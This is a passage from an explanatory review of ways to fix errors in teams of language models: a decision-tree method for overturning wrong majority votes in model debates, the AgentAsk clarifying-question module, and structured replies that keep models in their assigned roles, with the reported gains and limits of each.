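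The minority is usually wrong, so always siding with it would do great harm. The researchers therefore used a set of decision trees to estimate, from 22 measures of each debate, the probability that the minority was right. Ten of the measures describe how the models behaved, such as whether the lone dissenter kept its position and how often the others endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes, and eight come from GPT-4o, which rates the quality of the arguments without knowing the answer. The software overturns the vote only if this probability exceeds a threshold.

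It overturned 48 votes, 39 of them in favour of the right answer, and raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided alone, it switched to a correct minority answer more often (70 times) but also made 94 bad reversals, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points. Both results may be slightly pessimistic, because the paper counts every reversal that didn't lead to the right answer as a loss, even though the majority and the minority can both be wrong.

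The researchers picked the best threshold for each test set using the same predictions on which they report the gain, which tends to inflate the result. With a single threshold for all six sets, the gain was 1.08 points. A new user would need debates with known answers to train the decision trees and set the threshold. Without GPT-4o's assessments, the gain was still 1.43 points, so most of the benefit doesn't require an additional language model.

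The method did best on the GSM8K math problems, where all 11 reversals were correct. On science and technology questions from MMLU, 7 of 23 reversals were wrong. A lone member that points out a calculation error leaves clear evidence in the debate, but a well-argued mistake on a knowledge question can look much like a correct objection.

This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on a team of models from three companies, although the models were older and each had a different role. It rescued only 22% of the correct minorities, partly because the researchers chose thresholds that preserved at least 95% of correct majority votes. It also can't help if the model with the right answer abandons it during the debate, as often happened among Shu's seven judges, because there is then no disagreement left to examine.

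### Asking a question before passing work on

Some errors arise because a message is incomplete or ambiguous, and a brief question may be enough to fix them. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) classified errors in messages between agents and found four types:

- A wrong or distorted result, which the next agent reuses (36.8%).
- A missing detail, such as a unit or a condition (29.1%).
- An unclear reference, such as a name that two agents use for different things (27.3%).
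- A task that the receiving agent isn't suited to do (6.8%).

The AgentAsk module reads each message as one model passes it to another and decides whether to ask a question, whom to ask and what to say. It first learns from a stronger model's decisions. Reinforcement learning then rewards a question if it leaves nothing further to clarify and penalises it if another question has to follow. It also penalises asking too often and rewards a successful final answer. Across five benchmarks, AgentAsk improved accuracy by up to 4.69%, with less than 10% added time and cost.

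Questions preserve dissent and detail better than blocking, since they add information without removing a claim. They are less suited to an error the sender would confirm. If AgentAsk asked A whether the bridge really opened in 1878, A might say yes, which would give B even more reason to trust the date. Asking for the source would help more, but only if A had one or could look it up. The 4.69% gain was also the largest in any test, so it is a poor guide to what an average team could expect, and it doesn't separate mixed teams from teams of copies.

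### Fixing the form of the reply

Shekkizhar and colleagues had models give structured responses at selected points in the conversation, filling in set fields such as their role and next offer. This reduced echoing, in which a model abandons its role, to 9% of conversations, compared with an average of about a third in the main experiment. Unlike many of the other studies, this one mostly paired different models, although newer versions have since replaced them.

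The format helps a model keep its role but doesn't make its claims true. A model that correctly identifies itself as the customer can still accept a false price. The format can also hide a model's doubt from the next model unless it includes fields for the source and the uncertainty.
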